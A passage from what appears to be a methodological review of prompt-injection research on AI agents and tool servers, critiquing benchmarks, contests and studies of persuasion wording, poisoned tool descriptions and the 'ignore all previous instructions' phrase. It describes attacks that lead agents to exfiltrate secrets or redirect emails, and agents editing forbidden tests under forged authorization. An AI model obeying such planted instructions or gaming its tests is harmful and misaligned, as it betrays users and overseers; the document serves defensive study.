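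Between the two studies, the overall effect fell from 39 points to 16. The persuasion rate, which is the share of otherwise refused requests that a model accepts when the appeal is added, fell from 58% to 25%. Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop to the earlier study's easier request and its use of a small model without reasoning, and add that reasoning models are more resistant. However, the models, requests and prompts all changed at once, and the new study ran every model with reasoning switched on. Its results show that models can still be persuaded when reasoning is on, but not how much reasoning reduces the effect.

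It is also unclear how far these results apply to a harmless request from a tool server. An appeal may work by making a model less cautious about harm, but a request for feedback gives it little reason to be cautious in the first place. The appeals in these experiments also come from the user, whose requests the model is supposed to take seriously.

An order to ignore all previous instructions is a cruder claim to authority. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) added such an order to instructions hidden in trivia questions. Claude Opus 4 followed the hidden instructions in 32.0% of runs without the order and 23.9% with it. The rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 11.8% to 6.1%, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. Graves suggests that training has taught Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 to resist the phrase, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may respond to its commanding tone.

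The models needed help to read the hidden text, which makes the comparison uneven. The order always came with full decoding instructions, while the averages for the plain wording pool runs with full, partial and no help. The extra help should have raised compliance with the order, so the declines in Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 are probably real and may be larger than they look. Sonnet 4's increase could come from the extra help alone.

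None of these studies isolates politeness. Many of Geng's phrases contain "please" regardless of strategy, and praising a model isn't the same as asking it politely. A direct test would compare otherwise identical requests with and without polite wording.

### Peer example and the missing speaker

Most tests of peer pressure vary the people cited and what they do or believe at the same time. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated the two by changing only the supposed speaker, and tested six small open models. For each multiple-choice question, the model answered once, read six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

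| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

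Nearly all of the 56-point difference between the named peers and the request to double-check remains when the peers are removed, so a tester who compared only those two conditions would wrongly attribute all of it to peer pressure. Numbered people had less effect than no speaker, while the expert panel added 13 points. For the weather server, the control for "most agents leave feedback after a forecast" should therefore mention feedback after a forecast without mentioning other agents.

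Hu and Qu also put the wrong answer inside what looked like a retrieved reference, and the models lost 80.4% of their correct answers, about as many as with the expert panel. This suggests that material resembling a tool's output can influence a model as much as an explicit claim of expertise. But the experiment tested whether models would revise a belief, which is reasonable to do after reading a reference, and not whether they would take an action the user never asked for. It also used only models with at most nine billion parameters.

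In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) measured agents' actions, using much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had to repair software whose tests contained a contradiction, so no correct repair could pass them. The agents were not allowed to edit the tests. The first user message always mentioned that editing them would produce a pass. Some versions added that another agent had edited them without penalty, that another agent had edited them and been blocked, or that the edit was allowed, citing a forged authorization from a person in charge.

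| Information in the user's message | Runs | Runs with a forbidden edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 46 | 0 |
| Another agent did it, unpunished | 53 | 0 |
| Another agent did it and was blocked | 51 | 0 |
| Forged authorization | 52 | 3 |

These totals combine three models and three set-ups. Peer example produced no edits in 104 runs, but in 74 of them the system prompt had an explicit instruction not to treat a peer's behaviour as permission. The other 30 runs are a fairer test, although their prompt still banned edits to the tests. Zero edits in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

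Sol made two of the three edits, in seven runs with a full set of editing tools. Gemini made the third and undid it on the next turn. The difference between 3 of 52 and 0 of 46 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25, Fisher's exact test). Sol's reasoning provides slightly more evidence of a difference. With the full set of tools, it seriously considered making the edit in five of the seven runs with forged authorization and in none of the 13 with a peer example.

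Forged authorization is more than a stronger appeal, however, because genuine authorization might make the edit allowed, whereas another agent's misconduct doesn't change the rules. A test of authority alone would have the same senior person ask for the edit without claiming to authorize it.

A peer example can also give a model information about the risk of getting caught. When Okamoto's purchasing assistants learned from the system prompt that another company had been fined, the rate at which Grok 4.1 Fast chose certified suppliers rose from 8% to 92%. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered the rate significantly in only two of the twelve models.

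### Appeals in text from tools

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) comes closest to the test described at the start of this section. GPT-4o-mini worked through 20 office tasks, such as looking up the week's meetings, and the first tool's result contained an instruction to send data to an outside address or take some other harmful action. The study tested four wordings of this instruction once each per task, keeping the action and its target the same across wordings.

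| Wording in the tool result | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 5 |
| Presented as helpful to the user | 11 |
| Claims authority and urgency | 12 |
| Assigns the agent a new role | 15 |

The agent never used the attacker's target when no text was planted, so there is practically no incidental rate to subtract. It therefore matters little here that the two-by-two design lacks an arm with an appeal but no instruction.

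Rashidi reports that no difference between wordings reached significance, but tested each one only against the authority wording. The difference between authority and the plain instruction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Comparing the assigned role with the plain instruction gives p = 0.004, which remains significant after Holm's correction for all six possible pairs. So the wording did matter for this model, but it is less certain which difference mattered, because the texts varied in length and the role wording, unlike the plain one, told the agent to act before answering the user. The authority wording also combined a claim of rank with urgency.

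These requests are harmful, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested only with the authority wording and never followed the instruction. However, in nine of the 20 runs that placed the instruction in the first tool's result, the model called no tool and so never received it.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) had more runs per wording, with 120 for each wording and model. It tested injected requests to save something to an agent's memory, using five wordings in four layouts.

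| Model | "Save" | "Urgent" | "Remember" | "Note" | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.8% | 94.2% | 56.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 72.5% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.2% | 14.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Urgent wording did no better than an explicit request to save. The first two models' rates were already near 100% and could hardly rise, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate had ample room to rise and was 10 points lower with the urgent wording. The large differences correspond to how directly the text names the action. An agent told to save something knows which tool to call, while one told to note something may reasonably think that reading it is enough. A tester who compares an explicit urgent request with a vague calm one will therefore mistake the effect of clarity for the effect of urgency.

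*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) applied persuasion principles to injections against agents that browse the web. Of the successful attacks, 18.1% appealed to what others do and 10.4% appealed to shared identity. If every principle had the same number of attempts, appeals to what others do succeeded 1.7 times as often as appeals to shared identity. Whether either worked better than the same request with no appeal can't be determined from these shares.

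### The same instruction in different places

The same instruction can produce different results depending on where it appears. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied instructions about how to do a task, such as opening files one at a time instead of all in one batch. Across 192 sessions, the instruction appeared in the system prompt, the user's message, the tool layer or several of these. Models followed it in 26% of sessions when it was in the tool layer, compared with 55% otherwise. A model's makers would want a lower rate in tool text for unrequested instructions, but 26% is still well above zero.

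Shin reports that wording explained 35.8% of the variation in compliance and position 8.9%, and concludes that wording matters four times as much. Such shares depend heavily on which wordings and positions the experimenter includes. In a related experiment with six models, the plain wording produced no compliance in 60 sessions, while wordings with authority, urgency or an explicit ban on batch reading averaged 61%, 75% and 66%. The plain wording that Shin quotes only asks the model to check the files. If it never asked the model to open them one at a time, its 0% is the rate without the instruction, and most of the effect credited to wording comes from giving the instruction at all.

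The authority and urgency wordings also affected the models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 complied in 31% of sessions with the authority wording and in all sessions with the urgency wording, while GPT-4o complied in 62% and 48%, respectively.

An instruction's position in a series of tool results also affects how often it succeeds. When Rashidi moved the authority wording from the first tool's result to the second and then the third, successes fell from 12 of 20 runs to 4 and then 2, mostly because GPT-4o-mini often finished the task before reaching the text. Among the runs that reached it, the instruction succeeded in 12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7, respectively. A test of wording should therefore put every version in a result that the agent must read to finish the task.

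## Simulated benchmarks and what their success rates count

Rashidi's test, with 20 office tasks and an instruction planted among the tool results, is a small example of a simulated benchmark. Such a benchmark is a fixed set of cases, each pairing a user's task with a task injected by an attacker. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the week's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The mailbox and email tool are fake, so nothing leaks. After the run, separate checks determine whether the agent wrote the summary and whether it forwarded the emails.

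Most published figures on prompt injection are attack success rates, meaning the share of cases in which the agent did the attacker's task. They count different things, however. Some count tool calls that a model proposed, others count changes inside a sandbox, and one large public test mostly counts actions that the agent also hid from the user. The published rates also don't exclude actions that the agent would have taken without the injected instructions.

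### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

InjecAgent, one of two 2024 benchmarks that later ones followed, has 1,054 cases built from 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Each case gives the model a prepared tool result that already contains the instruction. The attack succeeds if the model generates the attacker's tool call, according to *SecInfer* (2025). Because the tool results are fixed in advance, InjecAgent can't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a low attack success rate could come from a resistant agent or an incapable one.

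*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a working simulation in which the agent calls tools and changes the state of an office workspace, a bank, a travel service or a Slack chat. It began with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs of user and injected tasks. According to *SecOPD* (2026), 560 of these come from the office workspace, so a success rate pooled across all pairs mostly describes office work. The pairs also reuse the same user tasks, so they carry less information than 949 independent cases would.

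AgentDojo has three measures:

- Usefulness is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- Usefulness under attack is the share it completes with planted text present.
- Targeted attack success is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the attacker's task.

Usefulness under attack and attack success can overlap, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo without any defence. Its usefulness under attack was 50.0% and the attack success rate was 57.7%. These add up to 107.7%, so the agent must have done both tasks in at least 7.7% of cases and could have done both in as many as 50%. A user is much less likely to notice a hijacked agent that still completes the user's task, so it would be better to publish the rates for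 all four combinations: both tasks, neither, only the user's and only the attacker's.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on three other benchmarks. Agent Security Bench splits each user task into two stages and gives the agent attacker-controlled tools alongside ordinary ones. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and the team added data-theft attempts to it.

| Benchmark | Attack success | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, under attack |
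|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| τ-bench with data theft added | 56.1% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 72.8% | 68.8% |

The attack success rate for a single model therefore ranges from 8% to 69%. Some of this variation comes from the benchmarks' different attacks, and some comes from their scoring.

### Errors that audits corrected

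The largest error that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found was in Agent Security Bench. At each stage the agent chose which tools to use, but the benchmark's code then added the attacker's tool even if the agent hadn't chosen it. The benchmark counts a call to that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped forcing the attacker's tools into the selection but left them available to the agent, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so the forced selection accounted for about seven eighths of the original rate.

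Even the remaining 9.25% may include incidental tool use. Some of the attacker's tools do ordinary, harmless things, and the benchmark counts any call to them as a successful attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say this is why attacks still had a 16.3% success rate on the original version under their defence, which removes suspicious text from tool results. They also found that some models, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama, called every available tool at every step, which earned a perfect score for usefulness. Such a model would call the attacker's tool whether or not the attacker's instructions influenced it.

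In AgentDojo, the main errors affected usefulness under attack. In several tasks the injected text replaced information the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill the user wanted to pay, so no agent could have completed them, even if it ignored the attacker. Other checks were too strict. One required a recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent failed if it sent the right summary and also a second message. After repairs, GPT-4o's usefulness under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. A tester using the original version would have attributed those 11 points to the injection. The tester could have discovered that the bill was missing by replacing the injected text with harmless text of the same length in the same place.

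CAISI also spent several days improving AgentDojo before its January 2025 evaluation, and fixed bugs in the default attack scenarios. Such problems are common in agent benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an automated audit of these benchmarks, reports 219 distinct flaws, concentrated in how the benchmarks handle input and compute scores. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. One flaw that affects every task can distort the overall success rate more than dozens that each affect a single task.

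A benchmark's scoring code can work correctly and still apply a crude rule. According to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), four of the five injection benchmarks it examined rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks for a matching tool call or environment state. The survey recommends examining the agent's whole sequence of actions instead. That would also help identify incidental use, because the sequence shows whether the agent had already started on the action before it read the planted text.

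### MCPTox and its four outcomes

InjecAgent and AgentDojo put the instruction in a tool's result. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) put it in a tool's description, the channel Invariant Labs had demonstrated with Cursor. They collected 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and added poisoned tools, whose text language models drafted and people checked. The paper reports 1,348 cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

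For each case, Wang and colleagues added the poisoned tool to a system prompt that already listed the server's legitimate tools, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded the tool calls it proposed. The harmful action always required one of the legitimate tools. The cases fall into three types. In the first, the poisoned tool is described as doing what the user wants, such as telling the time, but the description also includes an instruction to do something else first. In the second, the tool is presented as a background check that must run before certain operations. In the third, the description includes an instruction to change a detail of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email.

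Every valid output went into one of four categories:

| Outcome | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Success | Used a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action |
| Ignored | Followed the user's request as if the instruction were absent |
| Direct execution | Called the poisoned tool itself |
| Refused | Identified the instruction as suspicious and declined |

Direct execution counts as a failed attack because the attack is meant to be stealthy. A call to a trusted file reader attracts less suspicion than a call to an unknown tool, and a new tool might not have permission to read private files. Direct execution made up 18.9% of failures. Wang and colleagues still consider it risky behaviour because the agent was "successfully manipulated" into calling a tool that may be malicious.

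That interpretation is doubtful when the poisoned tool is described as doing what the user wants. If a user asks for the time and the agent calls a tool described as telling the time, the call is incidental tool use: the agent is doing its job and may have disregarded the rest of the description. But when the poisoned tool is presented as a background check that nobody asked for, calling it may be partial compliance. A run with the same tool and a clean description would distinguish the two, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

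Wang and colleagues divide successes by the number of valid outputs, a convention they take from InjecAgent. As with crashed runs, excluding invalid outputs gives an unreliable agent a higher success rate than counting them as inaction would. The invalid outputs may also not be a random sample, because following the unrequested instruction often takes an extra call, which gives the model another chance to make a formatting mistake.

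Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini, and the lowest 5.1%, for Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off. Changing a detail of a legitimate call worked best, at 46.7% on average, and posing as a background check worked in 26.7% of cases. (The paper gives 36.7% for tools that claim to do what the user wants, but the rates in its results table average about 31%.)

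Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases, and Wang and colleagues conclude that existing safety training is ineffective against these attacks. They undervalue cases where the agent ignored the instruction, which was the most common way for an attack to fail. An agent that does what its user asked is behaving well, and for these purposes it doesn't matter whether it also says it has spotted an attack.

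They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. The evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability is fairly strong, because switching it on raised the success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, by 22 to 35 points. The evidence that size does is weaker, because with reasoning on, the rates showed no clear trend from the smallest model to the largest (41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%).

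In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues moved InjecAgent's instructions into tool descriptions and tested them on Qwen3-8B. The instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and 0.0% without, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for their own texts. They suggest that the borrowed instructions failed because they didn't specify when to act. An instruction in a tool result arrives in the middle of a task, whereas one in a description sits among many others and needs a condition that triggers it. If that is right, the near-zero success rate is weak evidence of the model's resistance.

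### Task completion beside attack success

*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller benchmark of 32 cases with poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers ran each case five times on each of eight models, for 160 runs per model, using the same client and an isolated environment stocked with dummy private files. An attack counted as successful only if it left physical evidence, such as a new file or an entry in a server's log. Scripts gathered the evidence and a person verified it.

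Liu and colleagues report both how often the attack succeeded and how often the agent finished the user's task. Together, the two rates help show whether the user would have had any reason to suspect something. GPT-4o averaged 99.7% on attack success and 99.8% on task completion, so in at least 99.5% of runs the attack must have succeeded while the user still got what they asked for.

Task completion can also show whether an attack rate is low because the agent doesn't work. In cases that involved running system commands, the attack succeeded in only 15% of runs with Qwen3-32B, although the model completed 99% of user tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are sometimes safe because they can't follow a complicated attack. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes a similar result from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, where up to 86% of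 attacks partly succeeded and the developers spoke of "security by incompetence". This explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-32B very well, though, because it carried out 96% to 98% of attacks in three other categories. Having the user request the same commands would show whether the model could execute them.

The exact rates and the small differences between them need some caution. One failure in 160 runs gives a success rate of 99.4%, so no rate between that and 100% is possible. Yet six of the eight models have a rate of 99.7% or 99.8% on the cases that poison a familiar tool. These can't be plain shares of runs, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them. A filter placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to raise the attack success rate from 98.0% to 99.8%, a difference of about three runs, and they cite this as evidence that such filters can be counterproductive.

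The differences are larger in their comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tools. Instructions succeeded 95.2% of the time in the description of an existing tool and 82.8% of the time in a newly added tool. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' greater trust in familiar tools. But they worded the instruction as routine maintenance in the existing tools and as a mandatory condition in the new ones, which could also explain the gap.

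Four models appear in both benchmarks of poisoned descriptions, with very different results:

| Model | Attack success in MCPTox | Attack success in *When the Manual Lies* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.5% with reasoning, 23.7% without | 72.3% |

One likely reason for the gap is that Liu and colleagues count harm done through the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues classify as a failed attack. The test cases also differ, so it is not known how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

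Checking for physical evidence of an attack can miss cases where the agent complied and then undid the damage. Liu and colleagues saw some DeepSeek and Claude agents do this after noticing that the outcome contradicted the user's goal. If an agent deletes a file and then restores it, for example, a check of the final state might find nothing wrong.

### Running the same tasks without the injection

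Any of these benchmarks would record a 47% success rate for the weather server's request for feedback in the invented example earlier, even though 18 of those percentage points were incidental. Whether this matters depends on which action the benchmark counts.

| Test | Runs without the injected text | Could the counted action occur anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Yes, but they score only the user's task | Rarely, as with a payment to the attacker's account |
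| Agent Security Bench | Yes, with the same limitation | Yes, because some of the attacker's tools do ordinary things |
| MCPTox | None reported | Hardly ever for an email sent to the attacker's address |
| *When the Manual Lies* | None reported | Hardly ever for a planted marker file, but an agent might read an extra file by itself |

AgentDojo could supply most of a neutral control without new runs, by applying its check for the attacker's task to the clean runs that already exist. The resulting rate would usually be close to zero, but publishing it would be better than assuming it is zero, and would help catch faulty checks. For milder requests, such as reading one more file or calling one more tool, the rate in clean runs could be large enough to change the conclusion.

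### What fixed attacks miss

A benchmark with fixed attacks measures resistance to those attacks, which developers of defences can learn to recognise. PromptArmor, a defence that asks a language model to find and delete injected text, had a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with three stages of attack, moving to the next stage only when an attack failed. AgentDojo's existing attack succeeded in 8.0% of cases. Templates that disguised the instruction as trustworthy background information added 64.0 percentage points, and an attacking model that revised its text after failures added another 3.5, bringing the total to 75.5%. The attack success rate against Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, which rewrites every tool result, rose from 0% to 30%.

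These totals compare a success rate over many attempts with one from a single attempt. The second stage had seven templates and the third allowed ten rounds of revision, so the extra attempts, as well as the better disguise, could explain the rise from 8.0%.

In CAISI's evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. This evaluation has a stronger design in one respect, because CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured their success on the others. The 81% therefore isn't the result of fitting the attacks to the test cases. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, which they hadn't been written for.

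CAISI also added injected tasks that AgentDojo lacked: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails. Its breakdown of five injected tasks shows large differences that are lost in the 57% average. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the computer, but it seldom completed a long task that required stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average counts both tasks the same as sending an innocuous email to a stranger.

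### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

In contests, people write new attacks for each model as they go. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

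These low figures reflect a strict definition of success. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also give a final answer that revealed neither the action nor the injection. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the answer, which gives a success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts that produced the action passed the check, so its 0.5% success rate implies that roughly 2% of attempts produced the action. The two models differ by a factor of 17 on the headline measure, but by a factor of only about 8 on the action alone, which is what matters for measuring compliance.

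The denominator also affects the rate. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, so an attempt that nobody submitted counts as a failure. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. If participants had made more attempts that were bound to fail, the first figure would have been lower even with the same models.

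Incidental actions are a more serious possibility here than in the other tests, because Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resemble the user's task. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails and the injected text tells the agent to mark an important one as read. An agent sorting an inbox might do this without being told to and not mention it, in which case the run would pass both checks. A few dozen runs of each scenario without the injected text would show how often this happens.

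Attackers who try repeatedly can succeed even against a model that resists nearly every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the final results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would often lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as upper limits for single-turn attacks.

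The contest also shows how a fixed set of attacks can make strong models look more resistant than they are. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, none succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. The set included only 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and the overall attack success rate on that model was 2.5%. This rate would have been higher if the set had included more attacks that had worked on strong models. The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the contest, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse in the replay.

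Contrary to what Wang and colleagues found, more capable models were not clearly more vulnerable. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Reasoning appeared to reduce vulnerability. The replayed attacks succeeded on 30% of attempts against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are especially valuable for models that already withstand known attacks. Gray Swan has continued to hold such contests, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model developed by Reflection. The report also mentions a three-week bounty for attacks on finished agent products.

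### Several scores for one model

Laboratories publish injection scores when they release a model, and scores from the same laboratory can count very different things. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes two tests of coding agents, both from Gray Swan. One replays attacks from the contests, and the other uses an automated attacker.

| Test of coding agents | What the score counts | Fable 5.1 |
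|---|---|---|
| Replayed contest attacks | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 0.3% |
| Automated attacker | Share of single attempts that succeed | 9.26% |
| Automated attacker | Scenarios with a success in 200 attempts | 31 of 40 |
| Automated attacker, with Anthropic's extra detectors on | Scenarios with a success in 200 attempts | 18 of 40 |

The risk to a coding agent built on Fable 5.1 is 0.3% or 78%, depending on the row. The automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, while nobody had tailored the replayed attacks to Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls the automated test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the target in such detail and risk detection with every attempt. CAISI's evaluation, by contrast, held back some tasks from the attackers.

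Replayed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time across coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface. The rate was 0.0% for tool use, the category closest to tool servers. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, had an overall rate of 9.2%, and most of the rest had rates between 24% and 53%.

This comparison is limited in two ways. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's detectors for injected text, while the other developers' public models may include such safeguards. Anthropic's filter also sent about 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of the coding runs, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The rerouting made no visible difference on this test, as one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

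Anthropic leaves out any model that contestants had attacked directly, since attacks written for a particular model work better on it. This makes the remaining models easier to compare, and it also means that every score comes from a model that attackers had not yet had a chance to study.

### Whether agents recognise the test

An agent may notice that its mailbox is fake, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves more carefully than it would in real use, the test underestimates compliance. The test could also overestimate compliance, because an agent that believes nothing is real has less reason to avoid deleting a file. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has urged the US standards agency to support methods for dealing with evaluation awareness. None of the success rates above is broken down by whether the agent suspected a test, so the size and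 direction of the bias in these benchmarks are unknown.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models react to features typical of attacks. InjecAgent has an "enhanced" version with more forceful wording, which lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 8.3% to 3.8% when Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested it. They suspect that the text looked too malicious. Wang and colleagues added a tag that marked the poisoned instruction as important. The average success rate rose by 2.0 points, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rate for changed details fell from 47.7% to 6.4%. The model may have recognised a familiar test, or it may have learned to distrust such tags wherever they appear. In either case, a real attacker could leave out the tag, so the lower rate would be misleading.

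Several benchmarks contain obvious signs of an attack that a competent attacker would leave out. An example in MCPTox diverts email to an address containing the word "malicious", and *When the Manual Lies* checks for a file whose name indicates a break-in. A canary that looks like an ordinary order number or file name avoids this problem.

Realistic settings should help too. MCPTox uses the tool lists of real servers, and the contest's coding scenarios used copies of real software projects and transcripts of genuine sessions. Attacks on those coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for attacks on tool-using agents in simpler settings. If artificial settings made agents wary, one would expect the opposite, but the attackers' goals also differed between the two groups, so the comparison is weak evidence.

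A direct test would give agents the same instruction in a bare simulation and in a realistic one, with a neutral control in each, and compare how much compliance is attributable to the instruction. If the request is harmless, such as a call to a feedback tool, the realistic setting can use a real mailbox and a real weather server, so the agent has no simulation to recognise.

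## The same instruction in different clients

Published prompt injection scores are usually listed only by model. But the client puts the server's text into the model's prompt and carries out the model's tool calls. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular client, and the same model may score differently in another.

### What the client can change

Clients add a system prompt that users rarely see. It may encourage the model to be thorough, or warn it about text from outside. Clients also decide where the server's text goes in the model's input. In *MCPSecBench* (2025), Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, stated that it had to follow a tool's description, whereas a user's commands could override descriptions in Cursor and in OpenAI's client. This behaviour suggests that Claude Desktop treats descriptions as system instructions and the other two treat them as ordinary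 context, but a difference between the models could also explain it.

Clients also differ in what they do when two servers offer tools with the same name. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that Cursor always ran the tool that came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other one. Cursor had added each server's name to its tools but ignored those names when making the call. A tester who looked only at the model's output would have attributed the call to the wrong server.

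At the extreme, the choice of model hardly affects the result. Some clients let an extension attach a command to an event, such as a tool call, then run it themselves when the event occurs. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) planted malicious commands this way in seven clients. In three of them (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw), success rates varied little between models, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points. This kind of attack tests the client's permissions rather than whether an agent follows instructions in text.

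### Separating the model from the client

A tester can separate the model's influence from the client's by running every model in every client with the same user requests and server text. Each invented figure below is the rate of calls to the weather server's feedback tool with the instruction, minus the rate under the neutral control.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 47% − 18% = 29 points | 27% − 18% = 9 points |
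| Model B | 22% − 10% = 12 points | 32% − 10% = 22 points |

Moving from client 1 to client 2 lowers model A's attributable compliance by 20 points and raises model B's by 10. The interaction is the difference between these two client effects, or 30 points. Averaging over the models hides both effects, because the averages differ by only 5 points (20.5 in client 1 and 15.5 in client 2). Which model is more compliant also depends on the client, since A complies more in client 1 and B in client 2.

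Each of the four pairs needs its own neutral control, because a client's prompt can change how often the model leaves feedback without being asked. That makes eight arms. At these rates, a tester needs about 115 independent runs per arm, or 920 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

To measure coding skill, Vats and Golev ran each of two models in each of three clients on the same 50 tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of tasks in Goose and 50% in OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% and 46%. The gap between these two clients was 2 percentage points for Qwen and 8 for MiniMax, but even the 8-point gap had a 95% interval from 0 to 18, so 50 tasks were too few to establish that the client's effect depends on the model.

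The "client effect" also depends on what the tester keeps the same across clients. Vats and Golev gave all three clients nearly the same system prompt but left each with its own tools, context loading and retries. That is reasonable for comparing how clients organize work, but in an injection test it would remove the effect of each client's usual prompt, which may be one of the main reasons that clients differ.

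### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) reports the largest crossed test of planted instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 18 models in each of 12 developer frameworks, the libraries programmers use to build clients. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included as a no-framework baseline. Each pairing of model and framework faced 45 attack scenarios, which gave 9,720 combinations, or cells.

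In each run, the agent had access to a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious server that supplied the planted instruction. In 26 of the 45 scenarios, this instruction was in a tool's description. The workspace contained a planted secret, and the user asked for something ordinary. The planted instruction was typically to send the secret to an address that Shaikh and Montaruli controlled.

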